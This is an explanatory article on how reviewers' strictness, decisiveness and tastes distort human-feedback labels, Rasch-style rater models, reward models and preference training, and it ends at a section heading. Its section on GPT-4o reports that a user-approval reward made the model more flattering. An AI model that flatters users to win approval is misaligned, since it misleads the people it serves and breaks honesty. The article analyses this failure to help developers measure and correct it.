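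Reviewer severity explained only part of the change. An intermediate statistical model that treated ratings as ordered but had no reviewer terms had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. Such statistical models stretch differences near the top of a scale, where most of these ratings were.

The bigger problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system, and scores from separate fits don't automatically share a scale. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each fit makes its own reviewers' severities sum to zero. If the true severities are −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for the first system's reviewers and 0, 0.5 and 1 for the second's, both fits will estimate −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the second will place every summary's quality 0.5 too low. Ranking the systems requires correcting for one having stricter reviewers overall, but separate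 fits can correct only for which of a system's summaries went to its stricter reviewers.

The scales would be comparable if the same 15 reviewers rated every system and each was equally strict with all of them. But individual reviewers' estimated severity varied between systems, which could mean that they treated the systems differently, that the fits had different zero points, or that the estimates were noisy. Noise is likely because each fit had about 22 ratings per reviewer (6,312 ratings over 19 fits and 15 reviewers) from which to estimate a severity and six thresholds.

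In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show one way to link separate scales. They compared a hatefulness scale based on people's ratings of social media comments with one based on ratings by nine language models. Before comparing them, they shifted one scale so that both gave the same difficulty to a survey question about sentiment. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not describe such a step.

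They tried a single model with a term for each system, but it couldn't be estimated, probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so the system's term can't be separated from the quality of its summaries. A simpler option is to fit all the summaries together with one severity per reviewer and no system terms, then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. That would put the systems on one scale, provided each reviewer was equally strict with every system.

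Many of the summaries also had only one reviewer. The model can adjust such a summary's rating for the reviewer's usual strictness, but it can't detect an unusual reaction to that particular text. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a "proof-of-concept" and recommend a larger study. Their results are reasonable evidence that these reviewers differed in strictness and in how they used the scale, but the new ranking is unconvincing without a joint fit.

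### Why agreement statistics miss severity

Developers usually check reviewers by measuring agreement, often with a correlation. But subtracting the same number from all of a reviewer's scores doesn't change their correlation with anyone else's, so a correlation can't show that one reviewer is consistently harsher. Suppose one reviewer gives four essays 500, 600, 700 and 800 points, and another gives them 300, 400, 500 and 600. The correlation is 1, yet with a pass mark of 600, the first reviewer passes three essays and the second passes one. Statistics that compare only rankings have the same weakness.

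A large audit of AI graders found, in real scores, that graders can correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. These two models had correlations of 0.50 and 0.53 respectively, so choosing between them by correlation would have slightly favored the stricter one.

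The human scores came from unidentified graders on websites that correct practice essays, so they may not be the right standard. This affects the zero point for severity but not the spread between models. On four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained examiners, the examiners' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

Weighted kappa responds to severity because it compares the actual scores, but it combines severity with every other kind of disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.35 and averaged 147 points below the human scores, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a kappa of 0.33 and averaged only 23 points below. A team that saw only the kappas could not tell that Claude Opus 4.6 was much stricter.

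Severity matters most when a score has to meet a fixed threshold, as it does for approvals. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores from one of the strictest models. Correcting that model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. The remaining errors came from disagreement about particular essays, which a severity correction can't remove.

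Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with the human scores. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest difference in any swap was 0.029 in kappa, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could not have detected real effects smaller than about 0.11. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reported no comparable test of their new ranking.

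Raters can also agree well even when a scale is badly designed. The nine language models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well on whether comments called for violence (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance). But the thresholds for that question were out of order, which happens when some middle ratings are not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Merging neighbouring ratings can fix this.

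### When severity isn't a single number

The standard model assumes that a reviewer is equally severe with every output. Reviewer B in the job interview study violated this assumption and was far stricter about reply delays than about conversation structure. Relative severity can also depend on how the instructions are worded. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the grading guide, the models' order from lenient to strict stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.56).

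Severity can also depend on quality. On the Brazilian essays, the AI graders averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Some of this pattern arises because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the human happened to overrate, so any second grader will tend to score them lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on the English essays by sorting them with one examiner's scores and comparing the models' scores with the other examiner's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last.

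A reviewer who is generous to weak work and harsh to strong work is less decisive, in the sense used here, and subtracting a constant from their ratings won't correct for that. Some extended versions of the Rasch model therefore estimate each reviewer's decisiveness as well as severity. Others add a term for each combination of reviewer and output type, which requires enough outputs of every type that reviewers have rated in common.

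A team can test whether it needs interaction terms, as Bulut did for coding agents by adding a term for each pairing of model and scaffold. The fit improved by far more than chance would explain, so the effects of model and scaffold weren't simply additive, although the pairings varied much less than the models did. When Bulut left these terms out in the subset where models and scaffolds overlapped, the share of variation credited to scaffolds rose from 14% to 19%. Leaving out interaction terms for reviewers could similarly make a reviewer's dislike of one kind of output look like general severity.

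Another assumption is that each output has a single level of quality, which fails when reviewers weigh correctness and warmth differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this and found that scores on the four criteria correlated closely enough to treat as one measure. But reviewers may also have let a general impression influence all four scores, which psychologists call a halo effect. The model treats the four scores as separate evidence. If they all reflect one impression, the true standard error of a summary's quality is about twice the model's estimate.

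Because the scores depended strongly on each other, Sunkavalli treats the Rasch model only as a "descriptive projection" and checks each conclusion about severity against simple averages. Asking the AI graders to score each criterion separately roughly halved the measured halo effect. Human reviewers could also score one criterion at a time, though this would take longer.

Even after adjusting for severity, quality estimates also depend on who is in the reviewer pool. Cong and colleagues compared people's adjusted quality scores for news summaries with those from seven of the larger AI judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 when the human pool contained five crowd workers and three experts, and 0.69 when it contained only the experts. Using one severity number per person didn't remove all the differences between the crowd workers' ratings and the experts'.

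Even when all these assumptions hold, estimates of severity are imprecise if teams share too few outputs. Suppose two teams of reviewers each judge thousands of outputs but share only ten, with one label from each team on each shared output and approval near 50%. The estimated difference in severity between the teams has a standard error of about 0.9, which is larger than the 0.54 difference that explained the whole drop from 80% to 70%. Labeling more unshared outputs won't reduce this error, and getting it down to 0.1 would take about 800 shared outputs.

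### Models that allow for drift

The standard model also assumes that severity stays constant over time. Estimating each reviewer's severity separately every week would allow for change, but one week's labels may be too few. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, ties each severity estimate to the previous one, on the grounds that people seldom change much between neighbouring periods. This partial pooling over time makes the weekly estimates more stable, but it may smooth over a sudden change, such as one caused by new guidelines. The team can allow for a break on the date the guidelines changed.

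Mignemi and colleagues model two other changes within a session. One term lets a reviewer's severity depend on the quality of the previous item, since a mediocre answer may look worse after an excellent one. A smooth curve lets the reviewers' average decisiveness rise with practice or fall with fatigue.

The model was tested on data from 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The order of the odours varied, and two odours were common to everyone, which linked the groups. Decisiveness rose from 0.86 on the first odour to about 1.10 near the eighth or ninth, then fell to 1.05. If approvals followed the same curve, an output with an 80% chance of approval at a decisiveness of 1 would have a 77% chance if reviewed first and an 82% chance at the peak. The previous odour seemed to influence some people strongly, but the estimates were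 too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Mignemi and colleagues compared models on a measure of predictive accuracy for which lower is better. Accounting for people's different reactions to particular odours, along with other extensions that didn't involve time, lowered it by about 1,500 points. Adding terms for order and practice lowered it by only another 14. Smell is an extreme case of personal taste, and a session of ten odours is short, so drift may matter more for people who review outputs all day. But a team with limited data should probably allow for severity that varies by type of output before it models drift within sessions.

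These models still need anchor items to detect a change in severity that all reviewers share.

### How much data the models need

Rasch models belong to a family called item response theory, which researchers now often use to compare AI models on benchmarks. Exam data usually contain thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while a benchmark may have a few dozen AI models and thousands of questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the standard methods still work with so few test-takers and so many questions. It compares four ways of fitting item response models, using simulated results for which the true values were known. The simulations were based on six benchmarks and covered 18,000 conditions.

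Older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size but sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty, particularly when there were few models or the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. Bulut reports a warning that estimates for individual questions are poor with only 30 models.

These simulations concerned benchmarks, so the thresholds may not carry over to human reviewers, but the conditions are similar. A labeling project may have 20 reviewers and 10,000 outputs, most with one or two labels. Reviewer severities may also fall into two clusters if half the reviewers come from a lenient supplier and half from a strict one. Partial pooling with a single normal distribution would then pull the estimates for both groups towards the middle.

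Estimates of question difficulty from a small sample of models can be stable without being accurate. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), difficulties estimated from 12 models hardly changed when any one model was left out, with average correlations of at least 0.97. Any two of these estimates share at least ten models, so they would agree closely even if they were all wrong in the same way.

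Jiang and colleagues recommend a better check, which is to simulate from the fitted model. The team treats the model's estimated qualities and severities as the truth, generates artificial labels for the same assignment of reviewers to outputs, then refits the model and checks how closely the new estimates match those values. When Bulut did something similar for leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, the model recovered the abilities of observed runs almost perfectly. But its 95% intervals for untried pairings contained the true ability only 82% to 92% of the time, because six scaffolds were too few to estimate the uncertainty in their effects. A pool of six reviewers would probably have the same problem.

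The artificial labels follow the statistical model's assumptions, so this check can't test whether real reviewers follow them too. To test that, the team can hold back some real labels and see whether the statistical model predicts them better than a simpler method does. Bulut tried this with 36 runs, each combining a language model and a scaffold that appeared separately in the remaining data but never together. The statistical model's predicted success rates were off by 7.4 points on average, and predictions using the average of the same language model's other runs were off by 7.2.

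## Which shifts cancel in reward-model training

A team that wants labels only to train a reward model may not need to estimate reviewers' severity, because severity doesn't affect a reviewer's choice between two outputs for the same task. Severity does affect approvals and ratings, although some of the errors it causes in the reward model are harmless.

### What subtracts out of a comparison

Write u for the log-odds that a reviewer would approve an output seen alone:

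u(x,y) = b·q(x,y) − s − h

If the choice between two outputs depends on the difference between these values, its log-odds are

[b·q(x,y₁) − s − h] − [b·q(x,y₂) − s − h] = b·[q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂)]

Severity s is in both brackets because the same person judges both outputs, and the task offset h is in both because the outputs are for the same task. Therefore s and h cancel, but decisiveness b doesn't because it multiplies quality.

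Reviewer severity and the task offset both remain in an approval label. The reward model's input usually includes the task and the output but not the reviewer's identity, so its score estimates b·q minus the severity and task offset typical of that kind of task and output.

Ratings have the same problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the usual squared-error loss for ratings into two parts. One part measures how well differences between scores for the same prompt match the differences between ratings. The other measures how well the prompt's average score matches its average rating. Suppose one reviewer rates two answers 4 and 2, and a stricter one rates them 3 and 1. The difference is 2 either way, but the average falls from 3 to 2, so severity affects only the part of the loss that concerns averages. The Bradley–Terry loss has no such part. (Near the ends of a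 rating scale the separation is less clean, since a lenient reviewer may give both answers the top rating.)

The cancellation fails if different people judged the two outputs. Suppose a team builds comparisons from separate approvals, and two outputs each have quality 1.5, with b = 1 and h = 0. A strict reviewer (s = 0.5) has a 73% chance of approving one, and a lenient reviewer (s = −0.5) has an 88% chance of approving the other. When exactly one output is approved, there is a 73% chance that it is the one the lenient reviewer judged, although the two are equally good.

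If one reviewer had judged both outputs, each independently of the other, the reviewer's severity would cancel here too. If the reviewer approves exactly one output, the probability that it is the first is σ(b·[q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂)]), the same as in a direct comparison.

Labels from ordinary users also depend on whether they choose to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models copying an answer as requiring both a positive preference and a decision to act on it. Suppose 75% of users like an answer and 2% of those react, so 1.5% of all users react. If users with a different kind of task are twice as likely to react when they like an answer, the rate is 3%. The log-odds of a reaction are then 0.71 higher for an equally good answer, and a reward model trained on reactions would treat that increase as a lower task offset.

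### Why an offset shared by a prompt is harmless

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains the language model to maximise its average score minus a penalty, τ·KL, for moving away from the starting model π_ref. For each prompt, the model gains by shifting probability towards outputs with higher scores and pays for changing the probabilities it started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best solution:

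π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

To find the new probabilities, multiply each output's starting probability by exp(r/τ), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that they sum to 1.

Adding any amount c(x) to the score of every output for prompt x multiplies each numerator by exp(c(x)/τ). Z(x) is the sum of those numerators, so it changes by the same factor, and the probabilities stay the same.

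Suppose two outputs are equally likely at the start and score 1 and 0, with τ = 0.5. The multipliers are 7.39 and 1, so the trained model produces the higher-scoring output 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores leaves that figure at 88%. The model can't choose its prompts, so adding the same bonus to every possible output for a prompt doesn't change how it answers.

Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, cannot represent an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt. It defines an output's score as τ times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Rafailov and colleagues show that only one of the reward functions that differ by such an offset can take this form, because the probabilities for each prompt must sum to 1.

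The result requires the shift to apply to every output the model could produce. Cursor's reward rule doesn't meet this condition because stricter users lower the expected reward for showing a suggestion, while the reward for showing none stays at 0.

To cancel, the shift must also be constant on the scale that training uses. If a team uses the predicted probability of approval as the reward instead of its log-odds, stricter reviewing can widen the gap between two high approval rates, as it did for the stricter panel earlier. Training would then push harder towards the better output.

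Picking the best of several outputs for each prompt avoids this problem, because only the order of their scores matters. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot this way, with four candidates at a time. Users give many hearts to replies to goodbyes, but if that raises the scores of all four candidates equally, the same one is still picked.

### Strict reviewers for code, lenient ones for chat

Suppose a supplier gives code to strict reviewers (s = 0.5) and chat to lenient ones (s = −0.5). Every output has a quality of 1.5, with b = 1 and h = 0. Reviewers approve 73% of the code and 88% of the chat. A reward model trained on these approvals scores code at 1 and chat at 2 in log-odds.

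The prompt determines whether a task is code or chat, so this one-unit difference is a function of the prompt alone, c(x). It doesn't affect KL-regularised training or which of two programs scores higher. The same would be true if the task offset were one unit higher for code.

The difference does matter when scores are compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give two cases: keeping the top fraction of outputs across a whole dataset, and accepting every output above a fixed threshold. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 would accept all the chat outputs and reject all the code outputs.

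Real outputs vary in quality, which makes the effect less extreme. Suppose quality is normally distributed around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the outputs are code. With the same threshold, the team keeps 69% of the chat and 31% of the code, so code makes up 31% of the filtered data instead of half. The average quality of the kept outputs falls much less, from 2.30 to 2.20. A check of average quality could easily miss the problem, but a model trained on the filtered data would be trained on far fewer good programs.

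The same offset distorts comparisons between models tested on different prompts. A coding model would average 1 and a chat model 2, although their outputs are equally good. If both models answered the same prompts, the offset would shift both averages by the same amount.

Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove the offset, but it would also remove real differences in quality between prompts. In tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a version of this correction made six reward models select less helpful answers.

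Switching to comparisons would stop reviewers' severity from lowering the scores for code, but code could still score too low or too high relative to chat, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes a reward model trained on comparisons as "not an absolute measurement device". A team that needs one threshold for all tasks has to calibrate the scores with another kind of data.

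Offsets can also affect methods that train a language model directly on approvals. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that raises the probability of approved outputs and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to a reference point. It proves that, if the reference point stays fixed, a term that depends only on the prompt can change the values the method assigns to outputs without changing the preferences or the optimal policy.

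In KTO's loss, approving an output raises its probability and rejecting it lowers it. If both kinds of label have equal weight, the net effect is to raise the probability when reviewers approve the output more than half of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the total weight of approvals is 1 to 1.5 times that of rejections. At a ratio of 1, the threshold is the dataset's average approval rate instead of 50%. If all reviewers become stricter, this average also falls, so reweighting offsets most of the change.

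The shift does not cancel when only the code reviewers are strict. Suppose the dataset has equal amounts of code and chat, with approval at 73% for code and 88% for chat. The average is 81%, so training would at first lower the probability of the code outputs in the dataset and raise that of the chat outputs, although all of them are equally good.

### Strict reviewers for a new model's concise outputs

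Reviewer severity harms reward-model training when it depends on the kind of output. Suppose an old model writes long answers and a new one writes concise answers to the same tasks. Every output again has quality 1.5, with b = 1 and h = 0. Lenient reviewers (s = −0.5) labeled the old model's outputs in March, and strict reviewers (s = 0.5) labeled the new model's in April.

Approval is 88% for the long outputs and 73% for the concise ones, the same rates as for chat and code. But here the reward model is trained on both long and concise outputs for the same prompts. Because length predicts approval, the model learns a one-unit penalty on concision. This penalty applies to only some of the outputs for a prompt, so it isn't a function c(x) of the prompt alone and doesn't cancel.

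Its effect depends on τ. If the language model starts out writing concisely half of the time, KL-regularised training with τ = 1 reduces that share to 27%. With τ = 0.5 it falls to 12%, and with τ = 0.1 to about 1 in 22,000. Concise and long outputs are equally good, so the change doesn't improve quality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly argues that errors in combining people's preferences can look minor in the reward model but grow when a language model trains on it.

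The penalty shrinks if strict and lenient reviewers each judge some of both kinds of output. If strict reviewers judge 70% of the concise outputs and 30% of the long ones, approval is 78% for concise outputs and 84% for long ones, and the penalty falls from 1 to 0.39. With random assignment, it disappears apart from chance differences. Mixing strict and lenient reviewers still compresses the scores slightly. For example, an output of quality 1.5 gets 81% approval, or 1.42 in log-odds, while an output of quality 0 stays at zero log-odds.

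Comparing long outputs with concise ones would also prevent the penalty. Strict and lenient reviewers would each choose the concise output half the time, since the two are equally good. If both outputs in every pair came from the same model, reviewer severity would still cancel, but the labels would provide no direct evidence of how concise outputs compare with long ones.

This cancellation assumes that strict reviewers are equally strict about everything. If the April reviewers prefer longer answers, they will choose them in direct comparisons too, and the reward model will learn that preference.

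### How the mix of reviewers can change the winner

Pairing removes differences in severity but not in taste. Suppose one group of reviewers favours output A by 2 in log-odds and another favours output B by 1. People in the first group choose A 88% of the time, and people in the second choose it 27% of the time. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels, then

P(A wins) = 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.758

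A reward model trained without reviewer identities fits the combined rate, at which A wins 75.8% of the time, so it scores A higher than B by ln(0.758/0.242), or 1.14. If the groups' shares are reversed, A wins 39% of the time and its fitted advantage is −0.44. The reward model then scores B higher, although both outputs and every reviewer's tastes are unchanged.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same averaging formula for reviewers under strain. In both cases, collecting more labels doesn't remove the effect of a lasting change in the mix.

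The fitted advantage differs from the average of the two groups' advantages, which would be 1.4 with the first mix and −0.4 with the second. The logistic function flattens out for strong preferences, so the first group's preference of 2 counts for less than twice the second group's preference of 1. The average favours A whenever the first group supplies more than a third of the labels, but the reward model favours A only when that group supplies more than 38%. At 35%, the average favours A and the reward model favours the other output.

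Training can magnify the change. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to produce either output. With τ = 1, it would produce A 76% of the time after training on the first mix and 39% after training on the second, matching A's share of the votes in each mix. With τ = 0.25, it would produce A 99% and 15% of the time.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it produces B four times as often as A, training on the first mix with τ = 1 raises A only from 20% to 44%, so B remains more common even though the reward model scores A higher. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove more generally that, under direct preference optimisation, the optimal policy still produces the minority's choice more often than the majority's if the starting model favours it strongly enough. By contrast, KTO's update makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the minority's when approvals and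 rejections have equal weight.

Groups of reviewers sometimes differ enough to reverse the winner of a comparison, as trained writers and general readers did when they compared AI-written passages with human ones. Whether the reversal is an error depends on whose preferences the developer wants the reward model to represent. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including an average, a particular subgroup and each individual.

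### Decisiveness as a change of scale

If reviewers become half as decisive, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns score gaps half as large. Outputs of quality 1.5 and 0 then get scores 0.75 apart instead of 1.5. Their order is the same, but KL-regularised training depends on the size of the gap as well as the order.

With r = b·q, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(b·q/τ). Only the ratio b/τ matters, so halving the reviewers' decisiveness b has the same effect as doubling τ. Less decisive reviewers therefore leave the trained model closer to its starting behaviour. If the two outputs start out equally likely and τ = 0.5, the trained model produces the better one 95% of the time when b = 1 and 82% of the time when b = 0.5.

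If everyone's decisiveness fell by the same factor, reducing τ to 0.25 brings the share back to 95%. A team that chooses τ by testing the finished model may make this correction without knowing why it was needed.

A single τ can't correct for decisiveness that differs between tasks. If b is 1 for code and 0.5 for legal questions, the model will move further from its starting behaviour on code, even when outputs vary equally in quality on both tasks. Decisiveness also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. If the helpfulness reviewers become twice as decisive and the safety reviewers don't, helpfulness gets twice as much influence on the total.

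The usual tests of reward models can miss such changes. A common test measures accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the preferred output higher. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a paper on differences in how people use rating scales, proves that multiplying all scores by a positive number and adding a constant changes neither this accuracy nor which of several outputs scores highest. A team that checks only accuracy therefore won't notice if all the gaps between scores halve.

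Random guessing compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose 20% of labels are coin flips and the rest come from reviewers with b = 1. If each gap is fitted separately, a quality gap of 1 becomes a score gap of 0.78 and a gap of 4 becomes 2.05, so no single change in τ can restore both. The fitted gap can't exceed 2.20, because the worse output wins at least 10% of the time however large the true gap is.

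With approvals, lower decisiveness also changes the level of the scores. If s and h are zero and b falls from 1 to 0.5, approval of an output of quality 1.5 drops from 82% to 68%, while an output of quality 0 stays at 50%. Tasks with good outputs will therefore seem to have become harder relative to tasks with mediocre ones.

### Shifts by label format

Some changes in the labels should affect the reward model's scores. If harder tasks make the outputs worse, lower scores are correct. If a model's opponent improves, the model's win rate falls, but the reward model has access to both outputs and can score the opponent's higher without lowering the score of the model's own output.

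The table applies when the reward model's input doesn't identify the reviewers and approval scores are in log-odds. For comparisons, it applies when the same reviewer also judges both outputs for the same task.

| Shift | Approvals or rejections | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers become equally stricter | All scores fall equally, so KL-regularised training is unaffected | The same, except near the ends of the scale | Cancels |
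| Strict reviewers get certain tasks, or the task offset rises | Scores for those tasks fall, which distorts thresholds and filtering but not KL-regularised training | The same, except near the ends of the scale | Cancels, but scores for different tasks aren't comparable anyway |
| Strict reviewers get one kind of output | The reward model learns a false penalty, which alters training | The same | Cancels |
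| Reviewers become less decisive | Score gaps shrink and the level of scores can change | The same | Score gaps shrink, as if τ were larger |
| The pool's tastes change | The preferred output can change | The same | The same |
| Outputs get worse on harder tasks | Scores fall, correctly | The same | Only a change in the quality gap has an effect |
| The opponent improves | The original output's score doesn't change | The same, if reviewers rate outputs separately | The score gap changes, correctly |

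## Evidence from reward models and possible corrections

Researchers can measure how much a reward model depends on its reviewers by testing it on labels from reviewers who were left out of its training data. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) divided their reviewers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of comparison data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, rotating so that each group was left out once.

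The reward models predicted the choices of left-out reviewers 69.6% of the time and those of reviewers in the training groups 72.4% of the time. The paper's appendix swaps these figures, almost certainly by mistake. Each group was left out in turn, so a group with noisy labels or close comparisons would have affected both figures about equally.

A loss of 2.8 points is small, but all five groups came from a team that OpenAI had screened for agreement with its own researchers. The test therefore measures the effect of replacing some reviewers with similar ones. Switching to a new supplier, or from paid reviewers to users, could cause a much larger loss.

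### Later tests on new reviewers

Raj trained a reward model on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 other participants. It correctly predicted their choices 64.0% of the time. Raj also reports 68.3% accuracy on a different set of comparisons, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much accuracy drops for new participants.

A more informative test is to train one model per group of reviewers and test each model on every group's labels. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) uses this kind of design for fairness judgments, with separate classifiers for different demographic groups. If group B's labels are only noisier than group A's, every model will do badly on them, including B's own. If B has different tastes, A's model will do worse on B's labels than B's own model.

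A large gap between a reward model's scores for two responses does not guarantee that a new pool of reviewers would make the same choice. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar gaps whether reviewers disagreed or agreed, even when training used every individual label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best possible fit gives a small gap to a comparison that splits reviewers evenly, but a real reward model estimates the gap from similar comparisons.

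### A separate calibration for each reviewer

Raj's method, PEBS, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores to predict each person's ratings. For reviewer j,

rating = α_j·r(x,y) + β_j + noise

The offset β_j is the rating that reviewer j gives an output with a reward of zero, so it works like severity with the sign reversed. The slope α_j is how much that reviewer's rating rises per unit of reward, which resembles decisiveness. PEBS fits a line to each reviewer's ratings, then shrinks the slope and offset towards the average, using the same weights as the partial pooling described earlier.

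The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants who had each given at least six ratings from 0 to 100.

| Calibration | Typical error on held-out ratings (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each reviewer | 23.7 |
| Separate lines, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.3 |

PEBS reduced error by 8.6% compared with fitting one shared line. Most of that gain came from fitting a separate line for each person, and shrinkage added only 0.4 points. Adjusting offsets alone reduced error by 7.5%, while adjusting slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%, so the method mainly corrects for differences in severity. It did not change accuracy on comparisons.

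The Bradley–Terry loss improved by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a minority of people with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because an offset should cancel when one person judges both outputs.

The gain also fell to 5.9% in a harder test, where Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings. The method replicated well on PluriHarms (9.7%) but barely on a third dataset (1.2%), and predictions got worse for 28% of people. PEBS needs about five ratings from a reviewer to beat the shared line, and with around three it does worse. A reviewer with no ratings gets the average line, so PEBS can't help on the first day with a new supplier.

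In a side result, Raj found that the offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100. Of six demographic traits, only gender was clearly related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation. Weighting reviewers by age or politics would therefore not correct most of these differences in severity.

Raj also relabeled comparisons with the calibrated scores and trained new language models on the result. Accuracy on new people's choices rose by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. It isn't clear that the calibration caused these gains. Calibrating scores with a line of positive slope can't reverse the order of two outputs judged by one person, so the uncalibrated scores should have produced almost the same labels.

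### Accuracy when comparisons get closer

A reward model's accuracy can fall even if neither the model nor the reviewers have changed. Touvron and colleagues broke down the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model by how strongly the reviewer preferred the chosen answer. The last two columns below give an invented example of a shift towards near-ties, like the one in Meta's weekly batches.

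| Reviewer's grade | Accuracy | Share in March | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 40% |

Overall accuracy falls from 67.9% to 61.7%, although accuracy within each grade is the same in both months. This 6.2-point drop is more than twice the loss Ouyang and colleagues found with new reviewers.

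Even a perfect reward model can become less accurate at predicting reviewers' labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates how often reviewers choose the better output when quality varies at random. If reviewers' decisiveness b is 1 and quality gaps have a standard deviation of 2, they choose it 77.8% of the time. A reward model that always identified the better output would match their labels equally often. Halving the quality gaps lowers the figure to 67.5%. Halving decisiveness instead has the same effect, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two changes.

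A fixed test set can help show whether a fall in a reward model's accuracy comes from a change in reviewers or in the comparisons they label. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, and a team that does the same can test each new reward model on both March's set and April's. Suppose an unchanged model matches the reviewers' labels on 68% of March's set and 60% of April's. If April's reviewers then relabel March's set and the model matches 67% of their labels, about 1 point of the fall comes from the reviewers and 7 from the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons per set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1-point difference could easily be chance.

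The team can also report accuracy separately for large and small quality gaps. It is better to sort the comparisons by something the new labels can't affect, such as which models wrote the two outputs or how a separate panel scored them. Reviewers' own grades work poorly for this because new reviewers may choose "unsure" more often.

An old test set becomes less relevant as the language model improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy depends on the prompts and pairs of outputs used to measure it, whereas training applies the reward model only to the current language model's outputs. The team therefore needs April's set too, even though it can't directly compare accuracy on that set with accuracy on March's. Accuracy is also a limited guide to how well the trained language model will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*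 (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two.

The average reward score is no better at measuring change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 released reward models they tested gave lower average scores to answers in the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's helpfulness ratings barely differed. The average score could therefore fall in a month when prompts were longer, even if the answers were no worse.

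### User approval as a reward in GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o trained the model partly on approval itself, through a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was one of several changes in the update that each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changing the weights on two rewards can reverse which answer scores higher, even if no reviewer changes a judgment. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary reward and 1.5 points lower on the user reward. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the user reward, the frank answer leads by 0.25 points overall, but it trails by 0.25 when the weights are equal.

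OpenAI had also used thumbs up and thumbs down in its trials before release. If users tend to approve of flattery, that check had the same weakness as the training signal. Its other automated tests also looked good, but none measured flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Other kinds of feedback can share this weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views.

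OpenAI's update, which made its model more flattering, is good evidence that user approval can reward behaviour that the developer's own standard rejects. It doesn't test the effect of changing the reviewer pool, because OpenAI changed which signals it trained on and how much each one counted, and nothing in its account suggests that different people were giving the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

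### Why label-shift corrections fail

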